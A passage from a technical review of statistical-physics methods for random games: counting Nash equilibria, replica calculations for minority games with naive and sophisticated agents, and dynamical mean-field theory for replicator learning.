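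"Arbitrarily large" refers to scaled payoffs. With 10,000 strategies, a scaled payoff of 10 is only a tenth of a standard deviation. Good equilibria can still be much better than common ones. In a game with identical interests and $N=50$, a typical equilibrium gives each player a payoff of about 0.32 standard deviations, while the largest entry in the table, which is itself an equilibrium, gives about 3.5. Players who can talk before they play are unlikely to pick an equilibrium at random, so Berg suggests that the rare equilibria may matter when players are free to choose. Which equilibrium players reach by learning is a separate question.

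### Checks by computer

To test the predicted number of equilibria, Berg and Weigt listed all of them in 100 random games with $N=18$ for a range of correlations. Listing is slow because the work grows like $2.6^N$. The counts rise with κ as predicted, but finite-size effects are pronounced. At κ = 0 and $N=18$, the asymptotic formula for the mean gives about 66 equilibria, whereas $e^{0.282N}$ gives 159, so a growth rate estimated directly from such games would be near 0.23. For κ = 0, Berg therefore plots the simulated rate against $1/N$ beside the prediction for infinite $N$. These runs are better evidence for the trend with κ than for the precise growth rate. They are also the only test of the distance between equilibria, which requires knowing more than one equilibrium per game.

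One equilibrium per game is enough to test the predicted payoff, support and self-overlap. Berg used 200 games with $N=50$ and a variant of the Lemke-Howson algorithm. The algorithm follows a path of near-equilibria, in which at most one strategy violates the equilibrium conditions, until it reaches a true equilibrium. The results agree well with the theory, but the theory describes an equilibrium drawn uniformly from all the equilibria of a game, and the algorithm may not sample them uniformly.

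The Lemke-Howson algorithm may not sample equilibria evenly. Codenotti, De Rossi and Pagan (2008), in *An Experimental Analysis of Lemke-Howson Algorithm*, ran the standard version on millions of games with independent, uniformly distributed payoffs. The most common run took two steps, the fewest that can lead to a pure equilibrium, and the algorithm rarely found equilibria with large supports. Equilibria with small supports are a tiny minority, but *Nash Equilibria in Random Games* proves that a large random game very probably has at least one. If Berg's program had behaved like the standard algorithm, its average support at κ = 0 should have been well below 32 per cent. Berg repeated the algorithm in some way within each game, which apparently led it to more typical equilibria, but neither paper shows that this variant samples them evenly.

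Berg tested replica symmetry at κ = 0 with a version of the de Almeida-Thouless calculation. This test, too, covers only small deviations from the symmetric solution, which is stable against them for payoffs above 0.67. That range includes the peak near 1.78. At other values of κ, the overlaps $R_{ab}$ add terms and the standard analysis no longer applies. Since the solution is marginally stable at κ = −1, Berg speculates that replica symmetry holds for typical equilibria at every κ. Berg expects any failure to occur at large κ or when payoffs in different cells of the table are correlated.

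### Mean and typical numbers

By Jensen's inequality, the growth rate of the typical number of equilibria cannot exceed that of the mean number. At κ = 1, Berg's typical rate of 0.358 is indeed below Berg and Weigt's mean rate of 0.362. Because these rates are exponents, the ratio of the mean to the typical number grows exponentially with $N$. The mean is about 20 per cent larger at $N=50$, and would be roughly 20 to 150 times larger at $N=1000$, given the rounding of the two rates.

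Such a gap is expected. In the coordination game, the two averages agreed as long as two copies had zero overlap. Mixed strategies have positive overlap on average, because probabilities are never negative. The payoffs at two equilibria of the same game are therefore correlated, and a draw that makes one equilibrium more likely tends to make others more likely too.

How much the mean and typical numbers of equilibria differ depends on the model. Equilibria in ecology satisfy nearly the same conditions as in games, since each species is either present with zero growth or absent and unable to invade. *Quenched complexity of equilibria for asymmetric Generalized Lotka-Volterra equations* (2023) uses replicas to count these equilibria by the fraction of species that survive. When there are many equilibria, their mean and typical numbers grow at different rates with the number of species for most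 values of that fraction. When there is only one, the rates coincide, as they do in games at κ = −1. The method of combining delta functions, a determinant and replicas is now called the replicated Kac-Rice formalism, and *Non-reciprocal interactions and high-dimensional chaos* (2025) presents it in almost the same form as Berg's integral. *Typical number and stability of equilibria in large non-reciprocal complex systems* (2026) uses it to determine which features of a phase diagram based on mean numbers occur in typical systems and which come from rare ones.

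For random games, the mean number of equilibria is a good guide to everything in the table above. McLennan and Berg also proved its growth rate at κ = 0, where the payoffs are unrelated. Because the number of equilibria can't often be far above its mean, this proves that a typical game with unrelated payoffs has no more than about $e^{0.282N}$ equilibria. Their result gives no lower bound for a typical game. The evidence that most games come within 3 per cent of this rate is still Berg's replica calculation and the enumeration of games with 18 strategies.

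## Minority games, where the players' choice rules are random

In a minority game, all players have the same simple payoff rule, which rewards choosing what most others do not, but the rules they use to turn information into choices are drawn at random. Because the losses depend on the square of a random total, the Hubbard-Stratonovich transformation has to be applied before averaging over the disorder, as in the earlier example with an imaginary field.

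### Two lookup tables for each agent

In 1994 the economist Brian Arthur posed a puzzle in which people must decide independently whether to go to El Farol, a bar that is pleasant only when it is not crowded. Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang turned it into the minority game in 1997. Each of $N$ agents chooses $a_i=+1$ or $-1$, representing, for example, buying or selling. If the choices add up to $A$, agent $i$ receives $-a_iA$, so the minority gains and the majority loses. Together the agents lose $A^2$, which averages $N$ if everyone tosses a coin.

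Before each round the agents learn which of $P$ equally likely states the world is in. The state has no effect on payoffs and matters only because people react to it. Each agent owns two lookup tables that prescribe an action for every state. Chance fills them with random signs once, and the agent decides only which table to follow. With four states, her tables might look like this:

| State | First table | Second table |
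|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | −1 | +1 |
| 3 | +1 | −1 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 |

Her decision matters only in states 2 and 3, where the tables differ. In general, write the action in state μ as $\omega_i^\mu+s_i\xi_i^\mu$, where $s_i=+1$ for the first table and $-1$ for the second. In about half of the states $\xi_i^\mu=0$ and she has no influence, and in the other half $\omega_i^\mu=0$. Let $m_i$ be the average of $s_i$, so that $m_i=1$ if she always follows the first table and 0 if she uses both equally often. The average total in state μ is

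$$\langle A^\mu\rangle=\sum_i\big(\omega_i^\mu+\xi_i^\mu m_i\big).$$

The main parameter is $\alpha=P/N$, the number of states per agent, which is unrelated to the thresholds α in the zero-sum calculation.

### What learning minimises

Agents learn by keeping a score $U_s$ for each table. After a round in state μ, an agent adds $-a_s^\mu A/P$ to the score of table $s$, where $a_s^\mu$ is the action the table prescribed. She follows a table with probability proportional to $e^{\Gamma U_s}$, where Γ is her learning rate. She scores both tables against the actual total, although following the other table might have changed it by 2. Marsili, Challet and Zecchina call such agents naive in *Exact solution of a modified El Farol's bar problem*.

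Scores change appreciably only over about $P$ rounds, and in that time the randomness of individual choices averages out. With a bar for the average over states, the difference between an agent's two scores then changes at the rate $-2\,\overline{\xi_i\langle A\rangle}$ per $P$ rounds. This is minus the derivative with respect to $m_i$ of

$$H=\overline{\langle A\rangle^2}=\frac1P\sum_\mu\langle A^\mu\rangle^2 ,$$

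and since $m_i=\tanh\frac\Gamma2(U_+-U_-)$,

$$\frac{dm_i}{d\tau}=-\frac\Gamma2\,(1-m_i^2)\,\frac{\partial H}{\partial m_i},\qquad \tau=t/P .$$

$H$ therefore falls until it reaches a minimum. (Earlier sections used $H$ for a criterion to be maximised, but here lower values are favoured.) $H$ measures how predictable the game is. If $\langle A^\mu\rangle$ is positive in some state, an outsider who knows this can expect to gain by choosing −1 there. Naive agents unintentionally remove such opportunities as $H$ falls.

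The agents' total loss per round is a different quantity,

$$\sigma^2=\overline{\langle A^2\rangle}\approx H+\frac12\sum_i(1-m_i^2).$$

The second term comes from agents who switch between tables and so add noise to the total. Marsili and colleagues call agents sophisticated if they instead give each table the payoff it would really have earned. The score difference then changes at the rate $-\partial\sigma^2/\partial m_i$, and learning minimises the total loss because $-\sigma^2/2$ is a potential function of the game. When one agent switches tables, her average payoff rises by half the fall in the total loss. Selfish agents who understand their own effect thus end at a local minimum of the total loss, which is a Nash equilibrium.

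$H$ is a sum of squares of linear expressions, so it is convex and its minima form one connected set. $\sigma^2$ is linear in each $m_i$ separately, because the $m_i^2$ terms cancel. It can have many minima, which lie at corners, where each agent uses only one table.

### The average over lookup tables

In 1999 Challet, Marsili and Zecchina, in *Statistical mechanics of systems with heterogeneous agents*, used the replica method to find the minimum of $H$. The partition function is an integral over all average choices,

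$$Z=\int_{-1}^1dm_1\cdots dm_N\;e^{-\beta H},$$

where β is a device for finding the minimum and has nothing to do with Γ. In $Z^n$ each copy $a$ has its own averages $m_i^a$, and all copies share the same lookup tables. For one state, the weight contains $e^{-\beta\langle A^\mu_a\rangle^2/P}$ for each copy. The Gaussian identity with an imaginary field removes the square:

$$e^{-\beta\langle A_a^\mu\rangle^2/P}=\mathbb E_{z_a}\Big[\exp\Big(i\sqrt{\tfrac{2\beta}P}\;z_a\langle A_a^\mu\rangle\Big)\Big].$$

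The exponent is now a sum over agents, so the average can be taken one agent at a time. An agent's average action in state μ is $\frac{1+m^a}2$ times the entry in her first table plus $\frac{1-m^a}2$ times the entry in her second. Both entries are random signs, and averaging over them gives a product of two cosines,

$$\cos\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac{2\beta}P}\sum_az_a\tfrac{1+m^a}2\Big)\cos\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac{2\beta}P}\sum_az_a\tfrac{1-m^a}2\Big)\approx\exp\Big\{-\frac\beta{2P}\sum_{a,b}z_az_b\,(1+m^am^b)\Big\}.$$

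The approximation $\cos x\approx e^{-x^2/2}$ is accurate because the arguments are of order $1/\sqrt P$. Only the mean and variance of the entries matter, so tables filled with random numbers of mean 0 and variance 1 lead to the same result. Multiplying over the $N$ agents turns $m^am^b$ into the overlap $q_{ab}=\frac1N\sum_im_i^am_i^b$. What remains is a Gaussian integral over the $n$ fields:

$$\int\frac{d^nz}{(2\pi)^{n/2}}\exp\Big\{-\frac12\sum_az_a^2-\frac\beta{2\alpha}\sum_{a,b}z_az_b(1+q_{ab})\Big\}=\det\Big[I+\frac\beta\alpha(1+q_{ab})\Big]^{-1/2}.$$

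The determinant is that of the matrix with entries $1+q_{ab}$. The 1 comes from the states in which an agent's tables agree, because all copies of the agent must act alike in those states. There are $P=\alpha N$ states with independent table entries, so $\mathbb E[Z^n]$ contains this factor to the power $\alpha N$.

Now assume replica symmetry, with $q_{aa}=Q$ and $q_{ab}=q$ for different copies. The matrix in the determinant has the eigenvalue $1+\frac\beta\alpha(Q-q)$ for $n-1$ directions. In the remaining direction the eigenvalue is larger by $n\frac\beta\alpha(1+q)$. For small $n$ the logarithm of the determinant is therefore

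$$n\Big\{\log\Big[1+\frac{\beta(Q-q)}\alpha\Big]+\frac{\beta(1+q)}{\alpha+\beta(Q-q)}\Big\}.$$

Delta functions fix the overlaps, with conjugate variables $R$ for $Q$ and $r$ for $q$. A second use of the Gaussian identity, this time with a real field $z$, separates the copies of a single agent. The free energy per agent is

$$\frac FN=\frac\alpha2\,\frac{1+q}{\alpha+\beta(Q-q)}+\frac\alpha{2\beta}\log\Big[1+\frac{\beta(Q-q)}\alpha\Big]+\frac\beta2(RQ-rq)-\frac1\beta\,\mathbb E_z\log\int_{-1}^1ds\,e^{-\beta V(s|z)},$$

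$$V(s|z)=\frac\beta2(r-R)s^2-\sqrt r\,zs ,$$

which is the formula of Challet and colleagues.

### Agents who ignore their own effect

As β grows, $Q-q$ shrinks like $1/\beta$ and the susceptibility $\chi=\beta(Q-q)/\alpha$ stays finite. It measures how strongly the agents' average choices respond to a small disturbance. Setting the derivatives with respect to $q$ and $Q$ to zero gives

$$r=\frac{1+Q}{\alpha(1+\chi)^2},\qquad \beta(r-R)=\frac1{1+\chi}.$$

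The potential $V$ is then a parabola, and an agent's average choice $s$ lies at its lowest point within $[-1,1]$. This is $z/\lambda$ with $\lambda=\sqrt{\alpha/(1+Q)}$, cut off at ±1. Agents with $|z|\ge\lambda$ are frozen, which means that they always follow the same table. The others, a share $\psi=2\Phi(\lambda)-1$, keep using both. The remaining conditions are

$$Q=1-\sqrt{\frac2\pi}\,\frac{e^{-\lambda^2/2}}\lambda-\Big(1-\frac1{\lambda^2}\Big)\psi,\qquad \frac{\chi}{1+\chi}=\frac\psi\alpha,\qquad \frac HN=\frac{1+Q}{2(1+\chi)^2}.$$

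If the $m_i$ were unrelated to the tables, $H/N$ would be $(1+Q)/2$. Learning divides the average totals $\langle A^\mu\rangle$ by $1+\chi$. Solving the equations gives the following values. For comparison, coin-tossing gives $\sigma^2/N=1$.

| α | Predictability $H/N$ | Loss $\sigma^2/N$ | Frozen agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.74 | 8% |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 24% |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 43% |
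| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 59% |
| 0.3374 | 0 | 0.11 | 66% |

With 100 agents and 100 states, an agent loses 0.35 per round on average, about a third of what she would lose if everyone tossed coins. The game is still predictable, because the average total varies across states with a standard deviation of about 3.9. A newcomer who could pick the best action in every state would therefore earn about 2 per round, even after allowing for her own effect on the total.

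As more agents join with $P$ fixed, α falls and the predictability disappears at $\alpha_c=0.3374$, where there are about three agents for every state. The transition comes at $\psi=\alpha$ because making all $P$ average totals zero requires at least $P$ adjustable quantities, and only the $\psi N$ agents who use both tables can adjust. The susceptibility diverges at the same point, because $\chi/(1+\chi)$ reaches 1.

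Replica symmetry is plausible throughout this range because $H$ is convex, and it passes the de Almeida-Thouless test, which here requires $\psi/\alpha \le 1$. This ratio reaches 1 only at the transition. Challet and colleagues compared the predicted $\sigma^2$ with simulations at $P=64$, and Marsili and colleagues compared it with simulations of 101 agents with up to five tables each. Both found close agreement above the transition.

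More tables can harm naive agents. Marsili and colleagues find numerically that with $S$ tables each, the transition lies very near $\alpha_c=0.3374+(S-2)/2$. At $\alpha=1$, the agents are above the transition with two or three tables and below it with four. Any one agent would like an extra table because it helps her exploit any remaining predictability. But if everyone keeps adding tables, the loss eventually rises back towards that of coin-tossing. Marsili and colleagues compare this to the tragedy of the commons, in which individually sensible use ruins a shared resource.

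### Below the transition

When α is below $\alpha_c$, naive agents can make every average total zero, and they can do it in many ways. The minimum of $H$ is then a flat region instead of a point. No table does better than another in the long run, so nobody is frozen. The loss is

$$\sigma^2=\frac N2(1-Q),$$

and $Q$ varies over the flat region. The static calculation gives $H=0$ but no longer fixes $\sigma^2$, which depends on where the agents start and how fast they learn.

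The outcome can still be calculated if all scores start equal and learning is slow. Marsili and colleagues argue that the agents then stop at the minimum of $H$ closest to $m_i=0$. To find this minimum, the researchers add a small penalty on $Q$ to $H$ and then let the penalty go to zero. For small α their equations give $Q\approx\alpha/(1-\alpha)$, so the loss per agent is about 0.44 at α = 0.1 and approaches 1/2 as α goes to zero. Adding agents beyond three per state therefore makes coordination worse.

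Fast learning is much more harmful. Suppose the total in some state was positive. Many agents then raise the score of whichever table prescribes −1 there, and with a large Γ they all switch to it at once. When the state next occurs, the total is negative and they switch back. The result is a cycle of about $2P$ rounds in which crowds move together, and $\sigma^2/N$ rises above 1, so the agents do worse than by tossing coins. A small Γ smooths the choices and stops the cycle. (A footnote in De Martino and Marsili says that the static theory needs a large learning rate, which is the wrong way round.)

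Unequal starting scores also reduce losses, but only below $\alpha_c$. Galla, Mosetti and Zhang show this in *Anomalous fluctuations in Minority Games and related multi-agent models of financial markets* by comparing simulations in which all scores start at zero with others in which some tables have a head start. They call $H$ a pseudo-Hamiltonian because the true learning process does not lower it at every step. In 2006 they knew of no analytical solution below the transition. Above it, a calculation that follows the learning process itself gives the same $\alpha_c$.

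### Why such a small correction matters

Naive and sophisticated agents differ only in how they treat their own contribution to the total. If 10,000 agents toss coins, the total for all but one of them is typically about 100, and the remaining agent contributes 1. That contribution might seem small enough to ignore, as economists usually do when they assume that a single trader does not affect the price.

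But she judges a table by its average over all states. If there are also 10,000 states, the others' total agrees with the table's action in some states and opposes it in others, so these contributions largely cancel and average about $100/\sqrt{10{,}000}=1$. When she follows the table, her own contribution agrees with its action in every state and averages exactly 1, so it affects the score about as much as the others' total does. For other values of α, the others contribute about $1/\sqrt\alpha$, which is still of order one however many agents there are. In disordered magnets, physicists call the same correction the Onsager reaction term.

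A naive agent therefore undervalues whichever table she is using. Suppose that, given what the others do, her first table would earn her $D$ more per round than her second. She perceives an advantage of only $D-m$, and her choices settle where this is zero. If $D=0.6$, then $m=0.6$ and she follows the better table 80 per cent of the time. She freezes only if $|D|$ is at least 1. A sophisticated agent always follows the better table. Compared with using both tables equally, the naive agent gains $mD/2=0.18$ per round and the sophisticated agent gains 0.30.

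Marsili and colleagues also consider agents who make part of the correction. These agents add a bonus η, in the same units as payoffs, to the score of the table in use, so the perceived advantage becomes $D-(1-\eta)m$. An agent with η = 0 is naive, and one with η = 1 is equivalent to a fully sophisticated agent in a large game. Marsili and colleagues show that, if the others' behaviour stays the same, an agent's payoff never falls as she raises η towards 1.

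Above $\alpha_c$, the loss changes gradually with η. Below $\alpha_c$, the minimum of $H$ is flat, so even a tiny bonus determines where in the flat region the agents end up. It drives them towards the corners, where they no longer add noise, so the loss drops by a finite amount as soon as η is positive. In simulations with fast learning, the drop can be several orders of magnitude.

The sources disagree about where replica symmetry first fails for a very small positive η. De Martino and Marsili print a stability line that puts the failure at α = 1, while Marsili and colleagues put it at $\alpha_c$. The printed line leaves out the factor ψ, the share of agents who use both tables. With this factor, which follows from De Martino and Marsili's own general condition, replica symmetry requires

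$$\alpha\big[1-\eta(1+\chi)\big]^2\ge\psi ,$$

and the failure moves to $\alpha_c$.

### Nash equilibria

For fully sophisticated agents the function to minimise is $\sigma^2$, which adds $(1-Q)/2$ to the free energy per agent. The only change in the one-agent problem is that

$$\beta(r-R)=\frac1{1+\chi}-1=-\frac\chi{1+\chi}.$$

The parabola in $V$ now opens downwards, so its lowest point within $[-1,1]$ is always at an end. Every agent sticks to one table and $Q=1$. The condition for the susceptibility becomes $\chi/(1+\chi)=1/\sqrt{\pi\alpha}$, and the replica-symmetric loss is

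$$\frac{\sigma^2}N=\Big(1-\frac1{\sqrt{\pi\alpha}}\Big)^2\qquad\text{for }\alpha>\frac1\pi ,$$

and zero for smaller α. At α = 1 this is $(1-1/\sqrt\pi)^2\approx0.19$, compared with 0.35 for naive agents and 1 for coin-tossing.

The value 0.19 cannot be exact, because it fails the entropy test. In De Martino and Marsili's calculation the replica-symmetric entropy per agent is

$$\frac\alpha2\Big[\frac\chi{1+\chi}-\log(1+\chi)\Big].$$

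With χ = 1.29 at α = 1, this is −0.13. It is negative for every α above $1/\pi$ and goes to minus infinity as α approaches $1/\pi$. Marsili and colleagues therefore treat the formula as a lower bound on the loss.

A direct count can check the replica-symmetric formula without using replicas. For any fixed choice of tables, each $A^\mu$ is approximately Gaussian with variance $N$. The probability that the loss $\sigma^2/N$ is at most ε, for ε below 1, is then about $e^{-\alpha N(\varepsilon-1-\log\varepsilon)/2}$. If this probability times the number of combinations of tables, $2^N$, tends to zero, a typical game has no combination with a loss of ε or less. At α = 1 the count rules out losses below 0.10, which is compatible with the replica-symmetric value of 0.19. At $\alpha=1/\pi$ it rules out losses below 0.005, so the replica-symmetric value of zero is too low even for the best equilibrium.

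De Martino and Marsili improved the estimate with one step of replica symmetry breaking, and the resulting loss agrees very well with simulations. Like the replica-symmetric loss, it becomes zero at small α, but only below α ≈ 0.090. The direct count shows that this zero cannot be exact either, although the lower bound it gives on the loss at α = 0.09 is less than $10^{-7}$. De Martino and Marsili expect that an exact solution needs infinitely many steps. The comparison with simulations is also imperfect because the replica calculation describes the minimum of $\sigma^2$, which the simulated equilibria need not reach.

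They also counted the equilibria. An agent has no reason to switch if $2s_i\,\overline{\xi_iA}\le1$, and averaging the number of combinations in which this holds for everyone requires no replicas. The result can be written as

$$\frac1N\log\mathbb E[\text{number}]\to\max_{0<\gamma<1}\Big\{\alpha\gamma\Big(1-\frac\gamma2\Big)+\frac\alpha2\log\varepsilon+\log\Big[2\Phi\Big(\gamma\sqrt{\frac\alpha{2\varepsilon}}\Big)\Big]\Big\},\qquad\varepsilon=\frac{1-\gamma}{1+\gamma}.$$

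At the maximum, ε is the loss per agent at the equilibria that dominate the count. At α = 1 the growth rate is 0.206 and ε = 0.30. A game with 100 agents and 100 states therefore has about $e^{20.6}$, or nearly a billion, equilibria, and an equilibrium picked at random is only slightly better than the outcome of naive learning. As α goes to zero, the growth rate approaches $\log2$, so the number of equilibria grows at nearly the same exponential rate as the number of combinations of tables. De Martino and Marsili listed all equilibria in games with up to 20 agents and found very good agreement with the calculation. They conclude that the mean number of equilibria describes typical games well enough, though a small difference between the growth rates of the mean and typical numbers would not be visible in games of this size.

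Sophisticated agents benefit from extra tables. Marsili and colleagues replace $1/\sqrt\pi$ in the lower bound with the expected maximum of $S$ standard Gaussian numbers, where $S$ is the number of tables. This maximum is 0.85 for three tables. At α = 1, the bound falls from 0.19 with two tables to 0.02 with three, and the loss also decreases in their simulations.

### States made from the game's own history

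In the original minority game, the state is a record of which side won the last $M$ rounds, so $P=2^M$ and the agents generate their own information. An early simulation study by Andrea Cavagna concluded that drawing the states at random instead makes no difference. Challet and Marsili, in *Relevance of memory in Minority Games*, found that this is true for naive agents only below the transition, where each side is equally likely to win in every state and all histories are therefore equally frequent.

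Above the transition, some histories favour one side, so the next history is more likely to record a win for that side. Some histories become common and others rare, which reduces the effective number of states. Predictability and losses are lower than with random states, and more agents are frozen. The only change to the replica calculation is that the determinant for a history occurring τ times as often as average contains $\beta\tau/\alpha$ instead of $\beta/\alpha$. Challet and Marsili took the shape of the distribution of τ from simulations and determined its width self-consistently, and the result closely matches the simulated losses.

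For sophisticated agents, the source of the information matters much more. Each agent sticks to one table, so the same history always leads to the same total and the same next history. The game falls into a loop, which in the simulations of Marsili and colleagues contains only about $\sqrt P$ histories. The agents then only have to coordinate for those histories. With a million histories and a million agents, the effective α is about 0.001 instead of 1, and the loss per agent is nearly zero.

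### Access points and trend-followers

Mertikopoulos and Moustakas extended the calculation from two actions to any number. In their model, $N$ wireless users choose among $B$ access points, and a broadcast signal with $M$ possible values serves as the state. They represent the access points by vectors in $B-1$ dimensions. The total is therefore also a vector, so the Hubbard-Stratonovich transformation needs $B-1$ Gaussian fields for each signal value. The determinant has the same form as in the minority game, but it appears $M(B-1)$ times instead of $P$ times, so the loss is the same as in a minority game with $M(B-1)$ states. The loss does not depend on how strong the access points are if users fill their tables in proportion to strength.

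For example, 200 users with two tables each, five access points and 50 signals have an effective α of $50\times4/200=1$. The replica-symmetric loss is again 0.19 of the loss under random choice. Adding access points while keeping the signals fixed raises the effective α, and the users coordinate less well. Mertikopoulos and Moustakas also state that learning leads users to their most efficient equilibrium, but their argument shows that the loss keeps falling, which guarantees only a local minimum. Marsili and colleagues find that the equilibrium reached depends on the starting scores.

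In a market, some traders follow trends instead of betting against them. In *Statistical mechanics of the mixed majority-minority game with random external information*, De Martino, Giardina and Mosetti let a fraction $f$ of the agents prefer the majority side. These agents push $H$ up while the rest push it down, so the stationary state solves a max-min problem. They give the two groups separate inverse temperatures and analytically continue a replica number to a negative value, as Ichikawa later did for thermal games.

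The transition now satisfies

$$\alpha_c(f)=(1-f)\,\mathrm{erf}(x)-\frac{2fx}{\sqrt\pi},\qquad 2-(1-f)\,\mathrm{erf}(x)-\frac{(1-f)e^{-x^2}-f}{x\sqrt\pi}=0,$$

where $\mathrm{erf}(x)=2\Phi(\sqrt2\,x)-1$. With no trend-followers this gives 0.3374 again. With a quarter of them it gives about 0.08, so it takes some twelve agents per state, instead of three, to make the game unpredictable. At $f=1/2$ the critical value reaches zero, and when trend-followers are in the majority the game stays predictable at every α.

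The calculation is less secure for trend-followers than for the other agents. Trend-followers maximise $H$, which has many separate maxima, so replica symmetry is doubtful for them. De Martino and colleagues also leave out cases in which the trend-followers all choose the same side whenever one particular state occurs. Their predictions for $H$ and for the share of frozen agents still agree well with simulations.

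## Games without a common payoff function, and what learning reaches

In the coordination game both members of a pair receive the same payoff, so the game has a potential function. In many relationships the payoffs differ. A supplier may depend on a client who hardly needs that supplier, and one firm's gain may be its rival's loss. Suppose player $i$ earns $J_{ij}s_is_j$ from dealing with player $j$, while $j$ earns $J_{ji}s_is_j$, with $J_{ij} \neq J_{ji}$. The replica calculation starts from a Boltzmann weight, which no longer describes what players do in such a game.

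### Play that goes in circles

Two players with $J_{12}=1$ and $J_{21}=-1$ play a form of matching pennies, in which player 1 wants to match and player 2 wants to differ. From (+1, +1), player 2 gains by switching to reach (+1, −1). Then player 1 gains by switching, then player 2, then player 1 again, which returns them to (+1, +1). Each switch gains 2 for the player who makes it. A potential function would therefore have to rise by 8 over the cycle, but it can have only one value at (+1, +1), so this game has no potential function.

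For general payoffs, the gains and losses around the same square add up to $4(J_{12}-J_{21})$. The contributions of all other players cancel, so a large game has a potential only if $J_{ij}=J_{ji}$ for every pair.

Under the logit rule with β = 1, a player in the matching game who would gain by switching does so with probability 0.88 when she revises, and a satisfied player switches with probability 0.12. The four states are alike except for which player is dissatisfied, so in the long run each occurs a quarter of the time, whatever β is. Players tossing coins would produce the same frequencies, but under the logit rule with β = 1, moves in one direction around the square are about seven times as common as moves in the other. No free energy computed from the frequencies can show this difference.

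In a large random game, κ is the correlation between $J_{ij}$ and $J_{ji}$, just as it was the correlation between the two players' payoffs in the game with many strategies. The coordination game has κ = 1, and at κ = −1 every pair plays a version of matching pennies. Even at κ = 0.5, $J_{ij}$ and $J_{ji}$ have opposite signs for a third of all pairs.

### Random replicators, with and without a potential

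Replicator models show where the replica method stops. Each member of a large population always plays one of $N$ pure strategies, and strategies that earn more than average spread. If $x_i$ is the share of strategy $i$, scaled so that the shares add up to $N$, then

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=x_i\Big(-2ux_i+\sum_jJ_{ij}x_j-\text{average payoff}\Big).$$

The parameter $u$, which biologists call the co-operation pressure, makes a strategy less profitable as it becomes common. If $J_{ij}=J_{ji}$, the payoffs are the derivatives of

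$$H=\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}J_{ij}x_ix_j-u\sum_ix_i^2 ,$$

and $H$ rises until the population reaches a maximum. A replica calculation can then find the highest value of $H$ in a typical game.

Diederich and Opper introduced the model and found its replica-symmetric solution in 1989. Biscari and Parisi, in *Replica Symmetry Breaking in the Random Replicant Model*, showed that this solution is stable only when $u$ is above $1/\sqrt2\approx0.71$, for payoffs of variance $1/N$. The variance printed in their paper is half the one their formulas use. Above the threshold, the population returns to a single equilibrium after any disturbance, while below it the outcome depends on the starting shares. One step of replica symmetry breaking brings the predicted $H$ much closer to simulation results, but the prediction still fails as $u$ approaches zero.

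Galla points out in *Random replicators with asymmetric couplings* that real games rarely have equal payoffs for both sides. Assuming equal payoffs excludes zero-sum games and predator-prey interactions. Without equal payoffs, there is no $H$ to maximise. Around 1990, Opper and Diederich, and independently Heiko Rieger, had already turned to a calculation that follows the population through time instead.

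### Averaging over paths of play

The dynamical calculation replaces the sum over choices by a sum over paths, where a path records what every player does at every moment. Let $m_i(t)$ be player $i$'s average choice at time $t$. The generating functional is

$$Z[\psi]=\Big\langle\exp\Big(i\sum_i\int\psi_i(t)\,m_i(t)\,dt\Big)\Big\rangle_{\text{paths}} .$$

The generating functional is the Fourier transform of the probability distribution over paths, as *Dynamics of random replicators with Hebbian interactions* explains, and its derivatives with respect to ψ give the correlations between choices. *A unifying framework for mean-field theories of asymmetric kinetic Ising systems* (2020) uses it for a version of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model in which $J_{ij}$ and $J_{ji}$ are unequal and all players revise their choices at once by the logit rule.

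When ψ = 0, $Z$ is the total probability of all paths, which is 1 in every game. Rare games therefore cannot dominate its average the way they dominate the average of a partition function. We can average $Z$ directly, without taking a logarithm, introducing replicas or taking the limit $n\to0$.

Chan and Galla (2026), in *Complex dynamics in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick game*, carry out the average for players who learn. Delta functions select the paths that obey the learning rule, and their Fourier form brings in a conjugate variable $\hat m_i(t)$ for each player and moment. The payoffs then appear only in terms of the form $i\hat m_i(t)J_{ij}m_j(t)$. If they are Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2/N$, averaging over them gives

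$$\exp\Big\{-\frac{\sigma^2}{2N}\sum_{i\ne j}\int\!\!\int dt\,dt'\Big[\hat m_i(t)\hat m_i(t')\,m_j(t)m_j(t')+\kappa\,\hat m_i(t)m_i(t')\,m_j(t)\hat m_j(t')\Big]\Big\}.$$

In the large-game limit, the sums over $j$ settle at definite values. The sum of $m_j(t)m_j(t')$, divided by $N$, becomes the correlation $C(t,t')$, which measures how much the population at one time resembles itself at another. The sum of $m_j(t)\hat m_j(t')$ becomes, up to a factor of $i$, the response $G(t,t')$, the change in the average choice at time $t$ caused by a small nudge at the earlier time $t'$. Each player is left with an exponential that is quadratic in $\hat m$, and the Hubbard-Stratonovich transformation with an imaginary field makes it linear. The field is a random function of time, η(t), and a representative player faces the incentive

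$$h(t)=\eta(t)+\kappa\sigma^2\int_0^tG(t,t')\,m(t')\,dt',\qquad \langle\eta(t)\eta(t')\rangle=\sigma^2C(t,t').$$

The noise η represents what the others would do if she had never influenced them, and the integral represents their reaction to her earlier choices. When κ is positive, they have adapted in ways that reward her for repeating those choices, and when κ is negative, they have adapted against her. $C$ and $G$ must be the correlation and response that such a player produces. *Rank abundance relations in evolutionary dynamics of random replicators* (2008) notes that the representative player has a memory even if the real players react only to the present.

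Physicists call the result dynamical mean-field theory. Its parts correspond closely to those of the replica method.

| Replica method | Calculation over paths |
|---|---|
| Two copies of the game | Two moments in one game |
| Overlap $q_{ab}$ | Correlation $C(t,t')$ |
| Average of $\log Z$, by $n\to0$ | Average of $Z[\psi]$ itself |
| Replica symmetry | Play settles down and forgets its start |
| De Almeida-Thouless test | Growth of small disturbances over time |

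The two methods agree exactly where both apply. If play settles at a fixed point, $C$ becomes a constant $q$, and Galla's equations for the replicator model at κ = 1 are identical to the replica-symmetric ones. If play does not settle, one usually has to solve the equations for $C$ and $G$ numerically.

### Two populations and their equilibria

Galla compared learning with Berg and Weigt's equilibrium count in the 2006 paper *Two-population replicator dynamics and number of Nash equilibria in random matrix games*. Two populations, each with $N$ strategies, play only against each other. Payoffs have variance $1/N$ and correlation κ between the two sides. The replicator equation can describe either evolution or simple reinforcement learning. Galla adds the pressure $-2ux_i$ to the payoffs, and $u=0$ gives an ordinary two-player game.

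Small disturbances die out if $u$ is above

$$u_c=\frac{1+\kappa}{2\sqrt2} .$$

Above $u_c$ there is one Nash equilibrium and learning leads to it, while below $u_c$ the mean number of equilibria grows exponentially with $N$. The equilibrium count and the learning dynamics come from separate calculations, so their agreement on the threshold is evidence for it.

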